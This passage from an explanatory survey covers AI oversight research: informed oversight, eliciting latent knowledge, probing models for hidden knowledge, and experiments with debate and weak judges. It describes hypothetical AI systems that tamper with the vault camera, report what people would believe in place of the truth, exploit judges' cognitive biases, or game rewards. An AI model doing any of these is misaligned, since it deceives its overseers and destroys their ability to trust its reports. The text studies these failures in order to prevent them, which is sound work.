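Knowledge can move from one of these groups to another. The interaction between paroxetine and pravastatin first appeared as a pattern in side-effect reports. Once Tatonetti and colleagues could name the two drugs, they knew which hospital records to check. After they published the finding, a physician who had read the article could still overlook it. A pattern spread over thousands of details is harder to move in this way, because nobody can describe it briefly enough to look it up.

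### Learned facts and computing power

The theory of debate mostly concerns consequences the judge has not noticed. In the PSPACE results, the judge and the debaters start with the same question, and the debaters' advantage is that they can calculate more. A judge with unlimited time could work out the answer alone.

Lechner and colleagues expect AI's main advantage to be what it has learned. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that a standard computer, or at least a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any computer that could physically exist. If the thesis holds, a superhuman AI would face the same basic limits as other computers and would be unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE.

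Some AI systems do seem to solve problems of this difficulty. Lechner and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes proteins fold into. They think it succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature, and that this knowledge wouldn't help with every problem of the same form. They conclude that any theory of how to supervise AI should be mainly about learning.

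If they are right, theories based on computation alone leave out the most important case. Such a theory can show that a judge needs to check only one step out of a trillion, but that doesn't help if the step is "patients like this one do badly on paroxetine", which the physician can't confirm by calculating. Splitting the claim into smaller ones may only produce more claims of the same kind. Some versions of the theory consult a person as an oracle, whose answers count as correct, and the physician would answer that there is no known problem.

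The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a partial counterexample, since AI found consequences of known axioms that people had missed. Lechner and colleagues could reply that the models had learned from earlier proofs which steps tend to work. But even if the models needed that knowledge to find the proofs, people can check them without it, because Lean can confirm each step regardless of why the model tried it. The physician, however, can't assess the warning without some of what the model learned from the records.

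### What an overseer needs to know

The physician could refuse every recommendation that comes without a convincing reason. Christiano considers a similar choice in which an AI recommends a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics nobody can follow. Refusing all such proposals would permanently rule out much of what the AI could do. Approving them because similar designs worked before is risky, since the AI may know that the new design only appears to work.

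A reader suggested that the AI should explain each proposal, so the overseer could use the explanation as a hint. Christiano objected that the overseer may need a hint about why the proposal is bad, which is a reason to add an opposing debater. He also thought hints would not be enough to convey knowledge that an AI can have because of complicated regularities in its training data.

He called the general problem *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent, A, that chooses an action y, and an overseer, B, that gives A the reward B(y). B wants the action's true value, U(y), to be high. From A's point of view, maximising the reward is the same as maximising the true value if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means that A can't predict how the estimate is wrong.

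Suppose the physician rates paroxetine 8 out of 10 and another antidepressant 7. If the AI knows that the ratings are sometimes wrong but can't tell which ones, paroxetine is still its best guess. If it learns that paroxetine deserves a 3 for this patient, it will believe the other drug is better, but recommending paroxetine will still earn the higher reward.

The overseer can be smarter and better informed overall than the agent and still have this problem. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI plagiarises an obscure painting, and an overseer who knows far more about art may still reward the AI for original work because the overseer has never seen that painting. To avoid this, the overseer has to know every relevant thing the agent knows.

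Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define this requirement. Requiring the overseer to estimate every quantity more accurately than the agent would be too strict, because learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. For example, a physician who learns that a patient smokes will think lung disease more likely, which makes the prediction less accurate if the patient never develops it.

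The definition instead asks whom we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the agent's. The overseer *dominates* the agent if, for every quantity X and almost any fact Φ we might learn about what the two of them believe:

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

Suppose a physician with assistants puts the chance of a dangerous rise in blood sugar at 2%, while the AI's internal calculations imply 30%. If the physician dominates the AI, we should still say 2% after hearing both figures. If the AI's figure would change our estimate, we must think the AI has detected something the physician missed.

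A method of oversight is *universal* if it dominates every possible agent, using an overseer only slightly more powerful than the agent. Whether a method counts as universal depends on who is deciding whether to trust it. For example, a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Bob's point of view unless Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

Christiano considers how an overseer might keep up with agents that reason in different ways. One agent uses learned rules to predict what poker players will do. For example, one rule says that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. An overseer who has the agent's training data can follow its deductions, see how well the rules explain past games, and adopt the rules.

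Another agent simulates a room atom by atom. The overseer can run the same simulation, but it has to work out which atoms make up Alice before it can say anything about her.

A third agent fills in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule. One number turns out to be a good forecast of whether the stock market will rise. The others might be equally informative about the world, but they are unlabelled. The overseer can learn from past results that the forecast is reliable, but would find it much harder to work out what the other numbers mean and whether to trust them.

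Christiano doesn't expect every good method of reasoning to have a clear argument in its favour. In the last example, he thinks the overseer would have to learn from the results that the method works, then look for an interpretation of the numbers that explains why. He was tentatively optimistic that a sufficiently careful overseer could do this, but the overseer would have to do much more than listen to two debaters.

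### Inaccessible information

A model can make predictions that people can check while containing information that they can't. Christiano calls information *accessible* if the developer can check it directly, or if a model that learns to give checkable answers would also report it. The rest is *inaccessible*. For example, Alice's next words are accessible because we can wait and listen, but her current thoughts may be inaccessible, even if the model infers them to predict her words.

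A doctor can measure the patient's blood sugar next month, but will find it harder to check how high it would have been on a different drug, because the patient can't live through the same month twice. A randomised trial could estimate the average difference between the drugs, but it wouldn't establish what this patient's blood sugar would have been.

Christiano expects inaccessible information to be valuable. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing two options and keeping whichever scores better on some easily measured figure. It would use up everything the tests didn't measure, such as customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. He doubts that amplification or debate can be a complete solution on its own, because both will eventually miss knowledge of this kind.

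A developer could ask a model about facts the developer cannot check, and reward answers that sound plausible and consistent. But the model could then learn to give whichever answer would most please the trainer, instead of answering the question asked. Christiano points out that this may be easier to learn than putting what the model knows into words.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this problem more specific in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks good. But if the AI can predict that video correctly, it must in some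 sense know what produced it. The problem is how to train it to answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. The developer trains the reporter on cases simple enough for people to tell what happened, and hopes it will also be truthful in harder ones.

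Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 970 right, while the predictor has the correct answer for all of them. The direct translator, which reports the predictor's answers, agrees with 970 of the labels. The human simulator, which reports what people would say, agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. A student model trained on physicians' labels could similarly learn either to give the correct answers or to reproduce the physicians' labels, including their mistakes.

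If somebody who knew the truth corrected the 30 wrong labels, the translator would score 1,000 and the simulator 970. But the developer may have only people's judgements to use as labels. Even if people made no mistakes on the training cases, the scores wouldn't favour the translator, because both reporters would get 1,000. They would give different answers only later, when the AI found a form of tampering that people couldn't detect. The translator would then report that the diamond was gone, while the simulator would say it was safe.

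Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that avoids this even in the worst case. They propose a method, then try to describe a possible situation in which it would still produce a bad reporter. If they can, they look for a better method.

### Better labels

One proposal is to have a person tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and this person exploits number 9. Observers who think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observers will now get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone checking for all 100 weaknesses will get them right. This second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

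AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, perhaps using debate or amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these methods work as intended. Even then, a network may learn a pattern from data using much less computing than it takes to explain that pattern to people. They suggest that a future version of AlphaFold might take far less computing to train than a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If developers lack the computing to produce such explanations, their labels still reflect only what people can understand with the help available. The reporter can then get a perfect score by predicting what those people would say.

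So even if the debate were flawless and the physician learned everything the debaters managed to explain, the model might still predict better than the physician which patients do badly on paroxetine.

A more speculative proposal skips the explanations. A computer would search for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improve their predictions, and people would adopt them. But the most accurate picture may leave out familiar things. If it describes only atoms, people could predict the video perfectly and still not know which atoms are the diamond, so they could label what the camera shows but not whether the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

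### Favouring the translator

Better labels might not separate the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues also consider how each one works. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. A developer could therefore favour simpler reporters. But if the predictor is large and its concepts are very unlike ours, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of a person.

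Favouring faster reporters has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising because the translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that some carefully chosen set of training questions would make the translator the faster of the two.

The developer could also penalise a reporter for relying on the predicted video. The translator can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes it, whereas the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out what the camera will show. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that saves time by answering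 as soon as it knows what people will believe would say "safe".

The translator is also specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language. If someone rearranged the predictor's internal concepts, the translator would produce nonsense, while the simulator would still work as long as it could find the video. So the developer could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers with any other. That takes little memory if the predictor follows simple rules, as a simulation of atoms might.

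Finally, people could compare answers across cases. If two situations are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions the tampering only in that case is probably simulating a person. But a better simulator would make its answers consistent wherever people could check. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, but they aren't sure it would be easier than telling the truth.

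None of this shows that the methods would fail in practice. Some of the counterexamples need a predictor whose reasoning is very unlike a human's, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that training on easy questions might be good enough. At the time, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. The problem with the training scores is harder to dismiss, because it can arise whenever the people who supply the labels sometimes make predictable mistakes.

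### Rewarding measured outcomes

A developer can reward the AI when the patient's blood sugar is still low three months later, without using the physician's opinion. This rewards the AI for recommending a safer drug even if nobody can explain why it is safer, so it can bring out unexplained regularities as well as the other kinds of unrealised knowledge.

The amount of data needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the change in blood sugar varies between patients on the same treatment with a standard deviation of 60 mg/dl. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ between two drugs by the usual statistical standard, the number of patients needed on each drug is about:

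16 × 60² ÷ Δ²

For a difference of 48 mg/dl, the average rise in patients with diabetes, this gives 25 patients per drug. For 19 mg/dl it gives 160, and for 5 mg/dl about 2,300. Finding rare patterns takes even more data. If a difference of 48 mg/dl occurs in only one patient in 1,000, researchers would need records from about 50,000 people to find 50 such patients.

Somebody also has to try the drugs. If the physician rejects every alternative to paroxetine, nobody finds out how this patient would have done on one of them. And many outcomes take longer than three months to appear, or happen only once.

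A good reading doesn't guarantee a healthy patient, either. An AI rewarded for low blood sugar might recommend a drug that lowers it but damages the liver, or suggest taking the reading at a time of day when it tends to be low. The vault's camera can also give a good reading when something is wrong. Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras and sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it while a capable AI is searching for plans that look good on every sensor.

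Measured outcomes can also help a judge. Suppose the AI has given 200 unexplained warnings, physicians ignored all of them, and blood sugar rose sharply in 120 of those patients. Among 200 similar patients without a warning, it rose sharply in 30. A debater can cite these figures and the physician can check them. Nobody knows why the warnings are usually right, but the physician now has ordinary evidence that they are, and debate can reward the AI for acting on that evidence.

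This covers only warnings about things that somebody later measured. A good record is also weaker evidence about a new case if the AI could gain from giving a false warning there.

### Reading the model's internal state

Developers may be able to find out what a model knows without relying on what it says. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested this with models trained to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and only then. The researchers built 12 sets of questions and used linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes a question and use the result to classify an answer as true or false.

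The probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one because of Bob, especially probes of the model's middle layers. So training a model to give wrong answers doesn't necessarily erase the right ones. A model that has learned to tell physicians what they want to hear might still contain a usable record of what it learned from the patients.

However, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell whether a probe had found them. If physicians supply the labels for a probe about drug safety, the probe might find what physicians believe rather than what is true. A probe is far too simple to simulate a physician, but the language model may already do so because it was trained on a lot of physicians' writing, and the probe would then only have to read off the result. Such a probe would have classified the combination of paroxetine and pravastatin as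 safe before 2011.

### Looking for consistent answers

Some methods use no human labels and instead rely on true answers being consistent with each other. For example, a statement and its opposite can't both be true, and two different totals can't both be correct for the same sum.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a language model label a set of examples without seeing any correct answers. A search procedure looked for labels that the model could easily predict from one another and that contained few logical contradictions. The researchers then trained the model on these labels. In one test, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time, as often as when it was trained on correct labels, while people were right about 60% of the time. Training on human answers would have limited the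 model's accuracy on this task.

The method works only for ideas that already come naturally to the model. When the researchers invented a user who preferred poems that mention the sun, the method couldn't discover this preference. The failure is understandable, since nothing in the poems indicates what the user likes. Truth may often be easier to find, because it connects many different questions.

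But common human opinions can also be consistent and familiar to the model. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pairs of drugs as safe or dangerous, and the medical reference books are wrong about ten of them. The true labels and the books' labels may both be free of contradictions. The search will then choose whichever set the model can predict more easily, which may be the books' labels if the model has read the books many times. To find the ten mistakes, the developer would need other evidence, such as blood tests from patients who took both drugs.

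## Do judges reach better answers after a debate?

Developers can look for knowledge inside a model, but debate relies on a debater to put that knowledge into words that change the judge's verdict. Researchers test how often this happens by staging debates about questions with known answers and counting how many the judges get right. The debaters in these experiments are people, or models that were instructed to argue for an answer but not trained on the judges' verdicts.

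### Two ways to give the debaters an advantage

Debate can only help if the debaters have information or abilities that the judge lacks. Some researchers give the debaters a text that the judge can't see, so the judge has to rely on their quotes and arguments. Others show everyone the same material but choose debaters that are more capable than the judge, such as a large model arguing before a small one. The hidden text is like the hospital records, which the judge can't see either, while experiments with shared material mostly test whether debate can bring out consequences the judge hadn't noticed.

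The simplest test of debate is whether judges do better with it than alone. Many studies instead compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single debater argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Researchers usually choose the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, even if they would have scored 70% alone. So judges can do better with debate than with consultancy and still do no better than they would alone.

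### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Two early experiments found no gain. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers could look through a passage of roughly 5,000 words for 90 seconds, and chose between two answers to a question about it. They did better when they saw quotes supporting each answer. Adding a short argument for each answer didn't help further.

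Those arguments didn't respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. The judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the quotes alone and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counterarguments, a difference that could be due to chance. In both experiments the judges could search the passage themselves, so the text was only partly hidden.

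In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters defended different answers and could show the judge short quotes that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single debater argued for one answer. Some of the questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer, so the researchers put the highest achievable score at about 92.5%.

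On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges usually made mistakes in consultancies because they never got the decisive evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply it. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

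The judges also stated how likely they thought each answer was, and earned a score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who said "50%" and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer three times out of four, but they would have scored better on average by saying "50%" at once. This is partly because judges lose points for long sessions, and partly because they lose many points for confident mistakes.

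When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes, and it was so bad at lying that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo, and improved its debates by generating 16 candidates for each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 60% of the time on their own, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. When models judged, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%. The model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

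In earlier research, people who read the full stories without a time limit answered 89% of such questions correctly. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader had answered correctly, so readers would probably score above 89% on them. Even so, the judges did nearly as well as readers.

The rise from 60% to 88% is large, but judges started at 60% only because the researchers withheld the story. The judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read it. The experiments therefore show that two opposed debaters can pick out the right evidence for someone who hasn't read everything, but not that a judge can follow reasoning beyond their own ability. Picking out evidence would still be useful to a physician faced with millions of patient records. The result also depends on the confirmed quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater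 could invent a different story.

### Stronger debaters, same material

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests both designs on nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. When the article in a reading task was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest also did better after a debate than when they answered alone, though every judge did best when it could read the article.

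The results were less clear when everyone saw the same written question and no article was hidden. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after a debate than alone, while debate made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, became less accurate. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro, perhaps because it was judging copies of itself and had little to learn from them. Three rounds of argument were no better than one.

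Kenton and colleagues also tested the strong model defending the answer it would have given on its own, which is closer to how a developer would use it. In *open consultancy* the model argues unopposed, and in *open debate* a second copy argues against it. Judges were much better at catching the model's wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

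This trade can lower the judge's accuracy and still improve the training signal. Suppose the strong model is right 84% of the time, as it was on these shared-material tasks. Suppose also that the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones after hearing one side, and 85% and 55% after a debate. (These acceptance rates are invented.)

| | One side | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts that are correct | 81.4% | 78.6% |
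| Accepted answers that are wrong | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| Model's accuracy after one round of rewarding accepted answers | 84.7% | 89.0% |

The last row is based on the same rule as the earlier example with three kinds of answer, that training depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. Here that difference grows from 5 points to 30. A judge who nearly always agrees with a good model is usually right, but the model learns almost nothing from that judge.

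In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the first model defended its solution without a critic. This was a fairer test than ordinary consultancy because no model had to defend an answer the researchers had chosen at random.

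The researchers scored the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores, a measure called macro-F1. It penalises a judge who approves everything. If 70% of solutions were correct, such a judge would be 70% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 41%.

Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often after a debate, and rejected right solutions about as often as before.

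In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. When judges in the successful pairings reached the right verdict after a debate, they had done some checking of their own at least 91% of the time. For one judge in the unsuccessful pairings, this figure fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage isn't enough for a pairing to succeed. Because the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's checking were always present or absent together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

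In the successful pairings, the judge scored well above its unaided level but only about as high as the critic, with the two scores within three points of each other. Most of the gain came from a single critique. Leaving out the later exchanges changed at most 6% of the verdicts in these pairings, so a developer labelling answers this way could use one critique instead of a full debate.

### Judges who already have an opinion

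The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates had not read the stories they were asked about, so in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The physician who is about to prescribe paroxetine already has a belief, which a debater has to overturn as well as supply a fact.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. GPT-4o could use relevant sources in its arguments, and the judges could ask questions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

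Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% among people with mainstream views, but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. The researchers therefore couldn't show that debate helped sceptics more than consultancy did.

Judges often gave way to a lone consultant. Consultants arguing for the right answer changed the minds of judges who had started out wrong 75% of the time, and consultants arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of judges who had started out right 51% of the time. Consultants were therefore only somewhat more persuasive when they were right. Debate led fewer judges to abandon a right answer. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

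*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and balanced each group so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but did not rise after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

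Guessing would score 50%, so the group went from worse than chance to slightly better. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The improvement is statistically significant, but with so few people the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so judges may still do no better than chance after a debate.

People's accuracy after the debate was also far below expert level. Carro and colleagues didn't report how specialists would do, but they tested several AI models on the same statements. Without a debate, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. The debate closed less than a third of the gap between people's initial accuracy and Gemini's.

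In another condition, the last question was about a different fact on the same topic. People were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as in the basic condition. This could mean that the debate had changed their general belief, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

Debate had mixed effects on the models that acted as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief, debate clearly helped two of the five commercial models.

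### Juries

A developer could ask several people to judge the same debate and combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues tried this by grouping the verdicts they had collected. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. Individuals in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, so taking a simple majority added only about one percentage point, as we would expect if people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. Weighting votes by confidence added about three more points, because confident people were right more often. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all verdicts.

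Some participants discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, but this didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who discussed the debate with two AI models improved by about three points, which could be chance.

Discussion could make juries of AI models less accurate. Researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true general belief and some the false one. Among copies in the minority, those with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

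Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better, with discussion raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so the gain may have come from the different models, the different roles or both.

### Persuasive style

Judges may also respond to how a debater argues, whether or not the argument is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to trust jargon or longer answers.

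The styles shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the style changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the effect might be smaller in unselected debates.

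A shift of this size matters most when the contest is close. If an honest debater would normally win 55% of the time, a dishonest opponent using such a style could reduce that to about 46%. Training on the verdicts would then favour the dishonest debater. The effects might partly cancel out if both debaters used such styles, but only one side did in this experiment.

Noticing the style may reduce its effect. The 30% of participants who later identified the side using it had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who voted against that side may have been more inclined to find fault with it.

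Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the study used only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first. The truth may have been harder to recognise in the two stories where the truthful side spoke second.

### Trusting the model

A judge who knows that a model is usually right has good reason to believe it, which makes its mistakes harder to catch. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers had told them that the model was correct most of the time but not always. Half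 the participants also got suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research had some value. But they ended up right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, about as often as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions.

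This study did not test full debate, but in a smaller experiment with 192 people and an older model, the researchers showed some participants one argument for each answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people alone. On the exam questions, people were less accurate the longer they talked to the chatbot, and most accurate when they didn't talk to it at all. They may have answered the questions they knew on their own and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

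This strategy can work surprisingly well. People alone scored 57.2%, which fits someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others. If the chatbot was right on 65.6% of the questions they didn't know, the strategy would score:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.656 = 0.80

The participants actually scored 75.4%. So people and a model can together outperform either one without the people being able to tell when the model is wrong. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the people know. (On the questions about a story, longer conversations were not linked to lower accuracy, and people who couldn't finish the story would seldom have known the answer already.)

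### Why the findings differ

The performance gap recovered allows a rough comparison across studies, with the unaided judge as the baseline and a reference score as the ceiling.

| Study | Judges | Unaided | After debate | Reference score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% | 89%, people who read the story | 0.97 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 84% | 92.5%, estimated maximum | 0.80 |
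| Khan and colleagues | Models | 48% | 76% | 92.5%, a model that read the story | 0.63 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 93%, Gemini 3 Flash without a debate | 0.32 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2% | 70.1% | 100%, every claim judged correctly | 0.19 |

The reference scores aren't equally demanding, so small differences mean little. But the three highest values all come from debates about stories the judge couldn't read. A single quote can settle a question about a story, and the judge knows the quote is genuine. The people in Carro and colleagues' study also lacked facts, but they had no confirmed quotes to rely on. When two fluent debaters contradict each other about the history of aviation, a reader who knows nothing about it has to decide which one sounds right.

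Judges also differ in how much room they have to improve. A model that starts at 93% accuracy can gain at most seven points but can lose many more. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief. They also see signs that the gap in ability between judge and debaters can be too small or too large, since a judge as strong as the debaters learns little from them and a very weak one can't evaluate their arguments. This would explain why debate made both the strongest and the weakest of Kenton and colleagues' judges less accurate on shared material. People don't fully fit this pattern, because they probably knew less about the topics than any of the models and still benefited.

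Debate's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. It looks best against a consultant who is wrong half the time, but a developer would be working with a model that is usually right, and simply believing that model is much harder to beat. On most of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, judges were no more accurate after open debate than after open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method of oversight had helped human judges do better than just hearing a leading model argue for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings passed a test of this kind, but the judges were models, and the tasks were programs and puzzles that a judge could check step by step.

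## Training a model on the verdict of a weaker judge

The debates described so far ended with a verdict. When a developer uses verdicts as rewards, the debaters may learn either to argue better or to fool the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to win debates about short stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the debate from both. Training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo trained on people's verdicts from earlier experiments. As the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, the judge became four percentage points more accurate. A model trained to argue for one side without an opponent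 also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. But the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, 75% when they read two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 68% with one consultant. Debates with a single round, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two.

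Arnesen and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend, and in every debate one of the two answers was wrong. The model therefore never learned to choose an answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on verdicts improves a model's own answers.

### The answerer, the critic and the judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, two years after their tests of debate without training. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The model trained on half of the problems, and the other half were kept for validation.

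The *answerer* writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The *critic* argues against the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, fills both roles, with different instructions for each, and can reason privately before writing. The *judge* is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays the same throughout training. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct.

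The answerer's reward, r, is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept its solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Penalties for breaking the format or exceeding the word limit are subtracted from these rewards.

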